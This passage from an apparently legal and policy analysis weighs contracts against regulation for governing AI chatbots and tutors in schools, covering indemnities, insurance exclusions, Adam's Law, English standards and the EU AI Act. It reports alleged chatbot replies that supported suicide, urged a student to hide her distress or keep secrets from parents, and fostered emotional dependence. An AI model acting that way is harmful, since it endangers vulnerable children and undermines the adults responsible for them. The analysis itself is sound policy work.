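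A vendor might also argue that its tutor speaks for the school. This would probably weaken its First Amendment defense, because a public school can usually choose its own message without violating anyone's rights but has no First Amendment right to avoid its state's tort law. The vendor would do better to argue that it shares the school's governmental immunity, which depends on state law and on how closely the school directed the vendor's work. If the vendor says instead that the tutor speaks for the company, it keeps its free speech argument, but it is then a private business giving individual advice to a child, much like the therapist whose patients can sue.

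A district can avoid most of these constitutional problems by putting restrictions, such as a time limit or a ban on romantic role-play, in its contract to buy an AI tutor. The vendor is free to refuse the sale, but if it agrees, the First Amendment seldom prevents a court from enforcing its promise.

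## The case for settling responsibility by contract

A district and a chatbot vendor can agree by contract on a time limit, which students may use the chatbot, which safeguards it must have, and who pays if a student gets hurt. The argument for leaving these decisions to them is that they know the most. The vendor knows how its product behaves, the district knows which students will use it, and the vendor can put a price on any safeguard the district wants. They can also revise the terms every year as the technology changes.

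Contracts can move faster than courts and legislatures. Megan Garcia's lawsuit lasted more than a year and ended without a verdict, and Congress hasn't passed the AI LEAD Act. On September 7, 2026, Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The academy is a teacher-training program that the American Federation of Teachers runs and Microsoft helps fund. Microsoft agreed not to give students "companion-style or relationship-oriented features" designed to make them emotionally dependent or keep them online longer than their work requires. It also had 90 days to make the same protections available to any US school district that asked.

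Standard forms let small districts use terms they couldn't have negotiated alone. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts, state groups and vendors, publishes a national agreement on student data. Once a vendor has signed the agreement's general offer, other districts can adopt the same terms by adding a signature. Districts and vendors have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's standard agreements since 2016, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*. The forms have mostly covered data protection so far, but a safety clause in a form this common could reach thousands of schools within months.

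### What current contracts cover

Most school AI contracts begin with who may use the product and for what. Google's service-specific terms for Workspace (2026) generally bar people under 18 from using generative AI, but schools with the main education editions may turn on Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for them. Those schools remain responsible for their own legal obligations. The terms also forbid districts from letting anyone use the AI for medical advice or diagnosis. Google probably had clinics in mind, but a student who asks Gemini whether she has bipolar disorder arguably breaks this rule, and the district has no practical way to stop her.

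MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, promises in its *Privacy policy* to avoid practices "reasonably likely to cause material harm to children", including emotional harm. But the promise applies only to student data that the company handles for schools, so MagicSchool could argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot's replies. Microsoft's agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction deals with conversations more directly. It requires Microsoft to evaluate its precautions for content about suicide and self-harm, including its crisis protocols, but sets no minimum score. The agreement also excludes general-purpose products such as search engines, so it wouldn't cover a tool like Google's AI Mode.

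Disclaimers remove promises that the law might otherwise read into a sale. Google (2025) disclaims "any warranties of any kind" not expressly included in its terms of service for Workspace for Education, and says in its AI terms that the output may be "inaccurate or offensive". A district also can't rely on a salesperson's assurance that the product is safe unless that assurance is in the contract. Google may update the service during the school year, so the model a district tested in August may not be the one its students use in December.

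Google caps each side's liability under the agreement at $1,000 or the fees the district paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a district on the free edition, the cap is $1,000. The cap covers negligence as well as breach of contract. If a court ordered that district to pay a family $2 million for an injury that was mostly Google's fault, the district would normally ask Google to contribute, but Google could reply that it owes no more than $1,000. The cap would bind the district, though the family could avoid it by suing Google directly.

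An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims. Google promises to defend districts against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as a copyright, but makes no such promise about injured students. In return, the district must indemnify Google against outside lawsuits arising from "any Customer Data", which includes whatever students type and, under the AI terms, what the chatbot writes back. Read literally, the clause would make a district pay Google's costs when a family sues Google over Gemini's replies to their child, without limit, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

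A court might well reject that reading. Clauses like this usually deal with customers who upload defamatory or pirated material, and California courts generally want clear wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence. Some states also restrict the indemnities that public bodies can give. But a district that signs without asking for clearer wording would have to argue these points after a lawsuit has begun.

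Model developers protect themselves against vendors in a similar way. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* requires a company that builds a tutor on OpenAI's model to indemnify OpenAI against outside claims related to the tutor, which can leave the smallest company paying the most. Microsoft, however, agreed to defend the academy and the teachers' union against claims by districts or users over its educational AI products. So a vendor will sometimes cover more than intellectual property, but the agreement doesn't give the same protection to districts, which families are much more likely to sue.

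The difference between data and conversations is clearest in the rules on reporting incidents. The consortium's national form, the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* that lawyer Mark Williams drafted with its members, requires a vendor to notify the district within 72 hours of confirming a data breach. A breach means someone obtained or released student data without authorization. If a chatbot advises a student to hide her self-harm, that isn't a data breach, so neither the agreement nor Microsoft's 72-hour rule requires a report.

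Privacy terms can make it harder to help a student. Under the national agreement, a vendor may use the exception for safety emergencies only after an authorized district employee declares an emergency. The vendor can presumably still alert the district, which controls the data. But if its system detects a suicidal student at 2 a.m., the vendor may have to reach that employee before it can tell a crisis service, unless the district gave permission in advance. PGCPS, the school district of Prince George's County, Maryland, asks AI vendors to verify that their models won't store student data or link replies to individual students. These limits protect students from leaks, but they also keep a vendor from connecting a student's conversations over time and noticing that the student is getting worse.

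Audit rights mostly concern security too. The national agreement requires a yearly security audit and lets the district see the report. The audit can show whether a hacker could steal the conversations, but not whether the chatbot handled them safely. Microsoft also agreed to fund independent research on how well its school AI works for different groups of students, and it can't edit or delay the results. Microsoft could fund tests of conversations about suicide on the same terms, but the agreement doesn't require that.

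Districts' own additions follow the same pattern. A Colorado amendment, Wilson Language Training's *Colorado DPA Acadience* (2026), forbids the vendor to train AI models on student data. The ban is useful, but it wouldn't help a student whose chatbot encouraged her to despair.

Termination is often a district's strongest remedy. Google lets districts leave at any time, although they must still pay any fees they have committed to. This right is worth less to a district whose lessons depend on Google's software. Even Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest district, was still reviewing its response when Google tied Search to AI in November 2026, according to Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*

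### Why the contract doesn't bind the family

The defendant in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) had contracted with Britain's postmaster general to supply mail coaches and keep them in repair. One broke down and injured its driver. An English court held that the driver couldn't sue the supplier because the driver wasn't a party to the contract. If that were still the law, a student would have no negligence claim against the company that supplied her school's chatbot.

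Courts have since abandoned that rule for dangerous products. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The duty came from the foreseeable danger to people who would use the car. A vendor and a district therefore can't contract away a duty that either owes a child. SchoolAI disclaims liability to "the Customer or any third party" in its *Terms of Service*. A student who never agreed to those terms is a third party, but the disclaimer shouldn't defeat her negligence claim.

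A vendor could ask the student to click "accept" or the parents to sign a form, but minors can usually cancel their contracts, and states disagree about whether parents can give up a child's right to sue. In 1988 Washington's highest court refused to enforce waivers that school districts required from students who wanted to play sports. Two years later a California appeals court accepted that a parent could waive a 15-year-old's claims before a hypnotism show at her school, but it let the case continue because the form may not have covered her injury. A waiver for a chatbot that students need for homework would be more like the Washington waivers, since the family would have little real choice. In England, businesses can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence, so most of this debate doesn't arise there.

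Contracts can also add to the duties a vendor owes students. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who agrees to provide a service that is necessary to protect other people may have to take reasonable care toward them. If a vendor promised a district that it would alert counselors to suicidal messages, and the district canceled its own monitoring as a result, a student could argue that the vendor owed her reasonable care in sending the alerts. A vendor may therefore hesitate to promise alerts.

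### When a student can enforce the contract

Someone who didn't sign a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. The California Supreme Court set out its current test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), in which an employee sued her employer's payroll company over unpaid wages. Plaintiffs must show that the contract would benefit them, that the parties had a motivating purpose to benefit them, and that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The employee lost because the payroll contract was mainly meant to help her employer.

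A student has a better argument if the contract contains a specific safety promise. A clause requiring the chatbot to stop discussing suicide and alert a counselor has little purpose except to protect students. But vendors often rule out such claims. Google includes a clause headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries", and Microsoft's agreement with the academy bars outsiders from enforcing its promises about information for families. The national data agreement has no such general clause, so students might be able to enforce parts of it, but their claims would be about misused data.

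Beneficiary status might not help a student much. A contract's limits normally apply to its beneficiaries too, so a student who sued under a contract like Google's could face the $1,000 cap. Courts also seldom award damages for emotional distress in contract cases, unless a breach of the contract was especially likely to cause it. The main advantage is that she wouldn't have to prove carelessness or persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. A district that wanted to give students this advantage could write into the contract that they and their parents may enforce the safety promises and aren't subject to the cap.

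### The chatbot whose maker ran out of money

A district that negotiates a generous indemnity still depends on the vendor's ability to pay. Los Angeles Unified agreed to pay a startup called AllHere $6 million for "Ed", a chatbot meant to guide students and their families. In June 2024 the company announced that it was in financial trouble and had furloughed most of its staff. The chatbot soon went offline, after the district had paid about $3 million.

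AllHere filed for bankruptcy in August. Keierleber (2024), in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*, reported that the company had $18,000 in savings and a $500 laptop whose password its former chief executive wouldn't provide. It owed about $1.75 million. An executive admitted that AllHere couldn't fulfill its contract with the district.

The reported problems involved money and data, not an injured student. But if Ed had harmed a child and a court had ordered the district to pay $5 million, AllHere's promise to reimburse the district would have been nearly worthless unless AllHere had insurance that covered the injury. Without it, the district would have had to share less than $20,000 with the other creditors.

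The contract's data rules apparently didn't help much either. A former AllHere engineer said he had warned district officials that the company was sending students' personal information to outside companies unnecessarily and processing most chatbot requests overseas, but had received no reply. Those practices would have violated the contract if his account is true, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024). Contractual rights help a district only if it discovers a breach and acts on it.

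Miami-Dade's schools had also hired AllHere. They paid about $1.6 million of a $1.8 million contract and withheld the final payment when the company's troubles became public, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. The district barred AllHere from bidding for future contracts only after the company was already bankrupt. Checking the vendor's finances beforehand might not have been enough, because federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with deceiving investors, who normally examine a startup's accounts more closely than a school does. She has pleaded not guilty.

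### What insurers have stopped covering

Insurance can pay when the vendor can't, so districts often require vendors to carry it. A Los Angeles County Office of Education contract requires coverage of at least $1 million per accident for cars and $2 million per claim for sexual misconduct. A district could also set a minimum for injuries from AI, if insurers would sell that coverage.

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so a company's ordinary liability insurance might cover a claim over a chatbot. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.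 A narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so a district with that version could still have cover for a student's physical injury.

Another form applies to the product liability insurance that a vendor might buy. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for bodily injury "arising out of" generative AI. Courts in many states read that phrase broadly in insurance policies. If a district's policy used the same wording, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the family blamed the district for poor supervision rather than for the chatbot's replies.

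It isn't clear how many school policies contain an exclusion. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide for a different industry, notes that the broad form is beginning to appear on policies and may affect whether companies meet the insurance requirements in their contracts. Schools could have the same problem. A vendor might show a district a certificate for $2 million of liability insurance when the policy excludes the only product the district is buying. Many districts also get their own cover from pools shared with other public bodies. These pools can write their own terms, so a district has to check its own document.

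In North Carolina, a school board's immunity depends on its insurance. If the policy excludes generative AI, the board can argue that it is still immune from claims over chatbots. The exclusion could therefore defeat a family's whole case, protecting the board as well as saving the insurer money.

### Three clauses that would reward better safeguards

A district could use its contract to make safety pay. One clause could link part of the fee to testing:

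> Before the vendor gives students a new model, an outside tester will run long practice conversations in which a student shows signs of distress. The district will hold back one-fifth of the yearly fee and keep students on the old model until the new one passes.

If a specialist spent half an hour scoring each of 500 conversations at $100 an hour, the scoring would cost $25,000 per model. A vendor could use one test for all its districts. Keeping an old model running for schools after other customers have moved on might cost much more, and a tutoring company that rents its model may be unable to promise to do so, because developers retire old models. On a $1 million contract, the vendor would also have to wait for $200,000 of its payment. The clause has no financial effect on a free product, so a district would have to keep the product switched off until it passed.

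A second clause could cover dangerous conversations in the way that current contracts cover data breaches:

> If the vendor detects that a student may be in immediate danger, a trained person will review the conversation and call the district's emergency contact within an hour, day or night. The vendor will report any reply that breaks the agreed safety rules within 72 hours. The district won't end the contract over a problem that the vendor reports on time and fixes.

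Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes about five full-time employees. At $80,000 each, they would cost $400,000 a year, which is 40 cents per student for a vendor with a million students but $20 per student for one with 20,000. Small vendors would probably have to share a service. The reports could also become evidence against the vendor in court, so the clause gives the vendor something in return for making them. The district would also need someone to answer the phone overnight.

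The third clause would make the vendor responsible when its safeguards fail:

> If a student is injured because an agreed safeguard was missing or didn't work, the vendor will pay what the district owes the family, up to $5 million, unless the district had switched the safeguard off. The vendor will carry insurance for that amount with no exclusion for generative AI.

The cost depends on how often such injuries happen, which nobody knows. If they led to one $5 million payment a year for every million students, the vendor would need to pay $5 per student a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. A vendor whose safeguards halved the number of injuries would save half of the $5 if its insurer could detect the improvement and lowered the premium. The clause would also give districts a reason to leave safeguards on. But a startup's promise would be credible only if it found an insurer willing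 to leave the new exclusion out of its policy.

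## The case for rules set in advance by regulators

A contract protects only the students whose district negotiated it, and a lawsuit usually starts after a child has been injured. Supporters of regulation want every vendor to have basic safeguards in place before students use its product.

Regulators also avoid some of the problems that families face in court. To win damages, a family must prove that a chatbot caused its child's illness or death. But a vendor without a required time limit has broken the rule even if no child was harmed. A regulator can demand a company's internal test results without waiting for an injury, and it can act for children even if their parents never find out what the children were typing.

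Emma Doe's parents allege that Google rushed out Gemini 3 Flash. If it did, a rule requiring child safety tests before each release would have applied while Google could still delay the launch. Legislators can also keep a product off the market while they study it. In September 2026, California temporarily banned the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

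However, existing rules fit school chatbots poorly. In the United States, the federal laws written for schools mostly deal with data and images, and the state laws on chatbot conversations were mostly written for companion apps.

### The children's privacy rule and the Edmodo order

The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, applies to companies whose online services are directed to children under 13, or that know they are collecting personal information from them. These companies must notify parents, get their verifiable consent before collecting the information, keep it secure, and let parents review and delete it. The law covers a school chatbot that collects such information, but most middle and high school students are too old to be protected.

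The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated these requirements, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The FTC had also proposed to specify in the rule when a school may consent for parents, but it dropped that part because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to student privacy regulations. PIPC, a student privacy group, called this reason "a flimsy excuse" that left schools and parents uncertain.

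The FTC's older guidance therefore still applies. Under it, a school can consent to data collection in place of parents if the company uses the data only for education. A district that consents hasn't vouched for the chatbot's safety, but the company can then open an account for an 11-year-old without asking her parents, who might have asked whether the chatbot was safe.

The FTC has objected when companies pass their own legal duties to schools. Edmodo, which ran virtual classrooms for US schools, estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used them in 2020. Its terms made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA. In May 2023 the FTC announced an order against Edmodo for collecting children's data without proper consent and using it for advertising (FTC, 2023). The FTC also alleged that leaving compliance to schools was itself an unfair practice, the first time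 it had made that claim about a company's dealings with schools. It explained in a blog post that the legal responsibility stays with the education technology company.

A similar argument might work for safety. The FTC Act prohibits practices that cause substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. A student who needs a school laptop for homework can't easily avoid the chatbot on it, and her teacher can't change its replies. The FTC could argue that a vendor acts unfairly when it leaves schools to manage dangers that only the vendor can fix. But COPPA had already given Edmodo a clear duty, and no federal statute sets a similar duty for what a chatbot tells a student.

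### Student records and web filters

The federal student records law, FERPA, applies to schools that receive federal education money. It lets parents inspect their child's education records and limits who the school can share them with. A saved chatbot conversation might count as an education record if it is about the student and the vendor keeps it for the school. But FERPA doesn't require anyone to save conversations, read them or make the chatbot's replies safe. The Department of Education can withdraw a school's federal funding as a last resort, but that penalty is so severe that in practice the department relies on voluntary compliance.

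The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), the filtering law described earlier, binds schools that accept federal discounts on internet access. These schools must block certain pictures, monitor students' online activity, and adopt a safety policy that covers email, chat rooms and other direct electronic communication. Congress passed the law in 2000, when the main worry about chat rooms was strangers. A district could probably comply today without restricting chatbots. The Federal Communications Commission can make a school that breaks the rules repay its discounts, but it can't use CIPA to make a vendor change a chatbot.

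### Investigations and lawsuits by public agencies

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into the risks that companion chatbots pose to children, as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* noted. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent, to explain how they test their chatbots and limit harm to young users. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law. The agency moved closer to enforcement in 2026, when it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News.

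State attorneys general have broad consumer protection powers. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including Google and Microsoft, about chatbot conversations that supported suicide or proposed keeping secrets from parents. They asked the companies to test models before release and to recall products whose dangerous replies they couldn't stop, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The letter had no legal force, unlike the eight-state suit against OpenAI in October 2026 and the New Mexico order that requires Meta to adopt safeguards for its AI chatbots.

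These laws generally have no exemption for products sold to schools, so a state could sue a vendor that misled districts about safety. But a state's suit, like a family's, usually comes after the harm. Its main advantage is that the state can win changes for every child without proving what happened to any particular child.

### California's chatbot laws

California's SB 243, the companion chatbot law in Emma's case, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever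 is greater.

Some of these duties are modest. The law would not require a break reminder for a child who used a chatbot for two and a half hours every night. ArcaMax reported that Common Sense Media and another child safety group withdrew their support for the bill over "industry-friendly exemptions". Emma's parents may also be unable to rely on the law, because she lives in North Carolina and Google can argue that it protects only users in California.

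A stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported his concern that the restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally ban chatbots for minors. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that it would still have allowed educational tools. Newsom's concern was reasonable, because any general language model might foreseeably produce a harmful reply, and a vendor could be sure of complying only by excluding children.

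In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It asks for reasonable precautions instead of a chatbot incapable of harm. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 1, 2027, operators that allow children must do the following, among other things:

- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
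- By default, they must turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day.
- They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, diagnosing a child's mental health, discouraging her from confiding in an adult, or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.

Several of these requirements address conduct the families allege, such as AI Mode's advice to Emma to hide her distress. The two-hour limit would have cut Adam's reported daily use of ChatGPT in March 2025 by almost half. But the limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a determined teenager could switch to another company's.

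Adam's Law exempts chatbots that colleges provide only for educational use. It has no such exemption for schools, so a general chatbot on a school account is probably covered. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law's definition can cover a chatbot that wasn't built for companionship. An algebra tutor that can't recall past lessons might fall outside that definition.

A district might count as an operator, since the law defines an operator as any "person" who makes a companion chatbot available. But California courts may read "person" more narrowly. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state supreme court held that public school districts weren't "persons" under a law against defrauding the government, although charter schools were.

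The law also fits school accounts awkwardly. Only a parent with a linked account can change the default settings, so a teacher couldn't extend the two-hour limit for a long project. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents, but the statute lets them offer the crisis line instead. School accounts may have no linked parent, and the law doesn't require the operator to tell the school.

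If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. This would help families who now struggle to find out what the chatbot wrote.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 students could cost a vendor up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of most of the safeguards, but there is no $1,000 minimum and they have to prove their losses. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

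Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It repeals SB 243's three special duties toward them on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the replacements take effect. SB 243's suicide protocol remains in force throughout.

### Other states and laws about AI in schools

Several other states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, including Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. Most of these laws require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Oregon's law takes effect in January 2027. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a referral, and lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

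Whiteboard Advisors' *State Policymakers Move to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that most comparable laws exempt chatbots built into larger platforms, though Georgia's legislature left that exemption out of the bill it sent to the governor in spring 2026. Where the exemption applies, a state's chatbot law may not protect a student like Emma, who found AI Mode inside a search engine.

Laws specific to AI in schools usually regulate the school. Ohio required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026. Idaho passed a framework for generative AI in public schools, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Some legislators want to limit students' access, but The Learning Agency's *State AI Bills to Watch in 2026* found no proposal to ban AI from classrooms completely.

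Laws that require a written policy remove a district's incentive to avoid liability by having no rules. But a policy can't improve the chatbot's replies, so these laws could expose schools to more lawsuits without changing what vendors sell them.

The federal government may also challenge state laws. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to do so, the ABA Journal reported. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not child safety laws, so chatbot laws for children may be more likely to survive than most.

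### England's product safety standards

England has standards written specifically for generative AI in schools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets them out under 12 headings. The department added the last four in January 2026.

| Standard | What the product or its supplier should do |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Say what the product is for and which students it suits, with evidence for any claims |
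| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, on any device, with adjustments for age and need |
| Monitoring and reporting | Record prompts and replies, and alert staff to harmful content or signs that a child is at risk |
| Security | Resist attempts to get around safeguards, and test new models before release |
| Privacy | Explain in age-appropriate language how the product uses data, and follow data protection law |
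| Intellectual property | Get permission before using students' or teachers' work to train models |
| Design and testing | Test with a realistic range of users, including children |
| Governance | Assess risks and provide a way to complain about safety |
| Cognitive development | Give hints before full answers, and tell teachers when students ask the product to do their thinking |
| Emotional and social development | Avoid imitating a person or a friend, and set time limits that students can't bypass |
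| Mental health | Detect distress, direct the student to human help and alert the school when necessary |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, pressure and tricks that prolong use |

The mental health standard is much more specific than American law. Products should look for signs of distress such as mentions of self-harm, sudden increases in use at night and repeated refusals to end a session. Serious alerts go to the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff in charge of child protection. The vendor should confirm that person's contact details before activating the product and make them easy to update. Emma's lawyers say her school's monitoring software had an outdated contact of this kind.

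The standards also cover tutors built on another company's model. The supplier that works directly with the school is responsible for making sure that companies further up the supply chain meet their part of the standards. A school therefore doesn't have to work out whether a fault lies in the tutor or in the underlying model.

But the standards are guidance, and the department can't fine a vendor for ignoring them. It relies mainly on schools to refuse unsuitable products. The department's training materials, *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025), tell staff always to follow the standards. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), written the day after the January update was released, Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data welcomed the update but suspected that many tools already in schools would fall short.

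Schools have firmer obligations. They must have regard to *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the government's statutory safeguarding guidance, which means they need a good reason to depart from it. Under the guidance, they should appoint a safeguarding lead, train staff, have suitable filtering and monitoring, and check regularly that these work. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, checks safeguarding when it inspects state schools. Inspectors can therefore hold an English school to account for its choice of chatbot, whereas the vendor answers mostly to its customers.

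The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to some vendors. It covers generative AI services that search live websites or let users share content with one another, so it probably covers a tool like AI Mode. An AI tutor that does neither may fall outside the Act, even if its replies are dangerous. Services covered by the Act must assess the risks to children and protect them from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

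### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In education, these uses are deciding who is admitted or where they study, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Vendors of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Schools must follow the vendor's instructions and assign competent staff to supervise the system. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, on companies that break these rules.

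A tutor that grades students and uses the results to choose their next lesson is probably high-risk, because the Act's high-risk categories include evaluations used to steer learning. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis when a student asks probably isn't. The categories reflect a concern that an unfair algorithm could damage a student's education or career. As a result, a simple program that marks essays could have to meet the strictest rules while a general chatbot avoids them, even if students confide in the chatbot every night.

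Some of the Act's rules apply more widely. Since August 2026, vendors have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit a child's vulnerability to distort her behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that manipulates a lonely student into staying online, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm.

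The EU also bans vendors from using AI to infer students' emotions in schools from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that looks for distress in typed messages generally falls outside this ban, so a vendor could still meet much of the English mental health standard in the EU.

The rules for high-risk education systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The rules also have some force in private lawsuits, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it doesn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question.

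### Australia's codes on AI companions

In Australia, industry bodies draft codes for companion chatbots, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can then make them enforceable. The commissioner registered codes covering AI companions in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. Companies must keep children from sexual material and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The riskiest services must also check users' ages. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

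The codes bind online services, not schools. They categorise services by type and risk, so a general chatbot on a school account could have heavier duties than a tutor limited to mathematics. They mainly address harmful material, so a chatbot that never mentioned self-harm but slowly replaced a student's friends might comply. Schools have separate guidance in the Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools, which education ministers approved in 2023, but it carries no penalties.

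### Paperwork, exemptions and weak enforcement

Critics of regulation worry that vendors will produce documents instead of safer products. Adam's Law is open to this objection because it requires a risk assessment but sets no minimum score. Google could test a new model, record a poor result, describe the steps it took and release the model without a regulator's approval. A prosecutor would then have to show that those steps were unreasonable.

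Rules about particular features are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an inspector can check, for example, whether a student account shuts down after an hour. But such rules are also cruder, since a one-hour limit would stop a student revising for an exam as well as one in despair. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Adam's Law unless legislators amended it (CalChamber, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). According to the Assembly committee's summary, the coalition considered the requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome. Legislators have to choose between broad duties that vendors can meet with paperwork and precise rules that will sometimes give the wrong result.

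Costs are another concern, especially for startups that sell AI tutors to schools. Large companies can absorb them more easily and may even benefit. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), said that companies that pay for protections generally want their competitors to face the same requirements. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law suggests that the company expected the law to be tolerable, but it doesn't mean the law is weak.

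The legislature weakened Adam's Law before passing it. The version the Assembly committee considered in July 2026 required annual audits, allowed punitive damages and gave researchers access to anonymized audit data. The final law requires an audit only every two years and drops the other two provisions. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, so most firms that specialize in school tutors are probably exempt until then. A small company's chatbot can be as dangerous to a student as Google's, and the company may have fewer people working on safety.

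The long timetable also weakens the claim that regulation is faster than litigation. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and the first audits under the law named after him are due by January 2029, almost four years later. His parents' lawsuit might produce a verdict before then.

Enforcement also depends on an agency's budget and priorities. Edmodo never had to pay its $6 million penalty, because it had no money and had already closed its US business. In May 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Google for offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents managed their accounts. In EPIC's *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), the groups argued that letting parents opt out was no substitute for asking for their consent. The groups could only ask the FTC to act, because COPPA didn't allow them or the parents to sue.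 Laws that also let families sue, like those in California and Oregon, depend less on one agency.

### Compliance as a defense in court

Families' lawyers worry that a vendor will follow a weak rule and then use its compliance to defeat a negligence claim. In most American courts, compliance with a safety rule is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. The rule is usually a minimum, and a careful company may have to do more.

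Sometimes, though, courts treat compliance with the rule as sufficient. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a baby suffered severe brain damage after his mother gave him aspirin for a cold. The label warned of the danger in English, as federal rules required, but she could read only Spanish. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer didn't have to add a Spanish warning, because legislators and regulators were better placed to decide which languages a label needed. A vendor could similarly argue that the legislature weighed the benefits and risks when it set a two-hour limit, so a jury shouldn't choose 90 minutes instead.

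Federal approval can block lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state claims over a heart catheter that had burst during surgery, because federal regulators had approved the device and a statute ruled out additional state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a claim over a drug's warning label that the same agency had approved, because Congress had passed no similar statute for prescription drugs. If Congress required federal approval for school chatbots, the wording of that law could determine whether injured students kept their right to sue.

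California's legislature addressed this problem in Adam's Law, which states that its duties are "cumulative" and don't relieve an operator of duties under any other law. A vendor that follows it can still be liable for negligence or a defective design. The vendor can tell the jury that it did everything the state required, and the family can answer that the vendor knew from its own records that this wasn't enough.

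## How foreseeable the harms are and how well safeguards work

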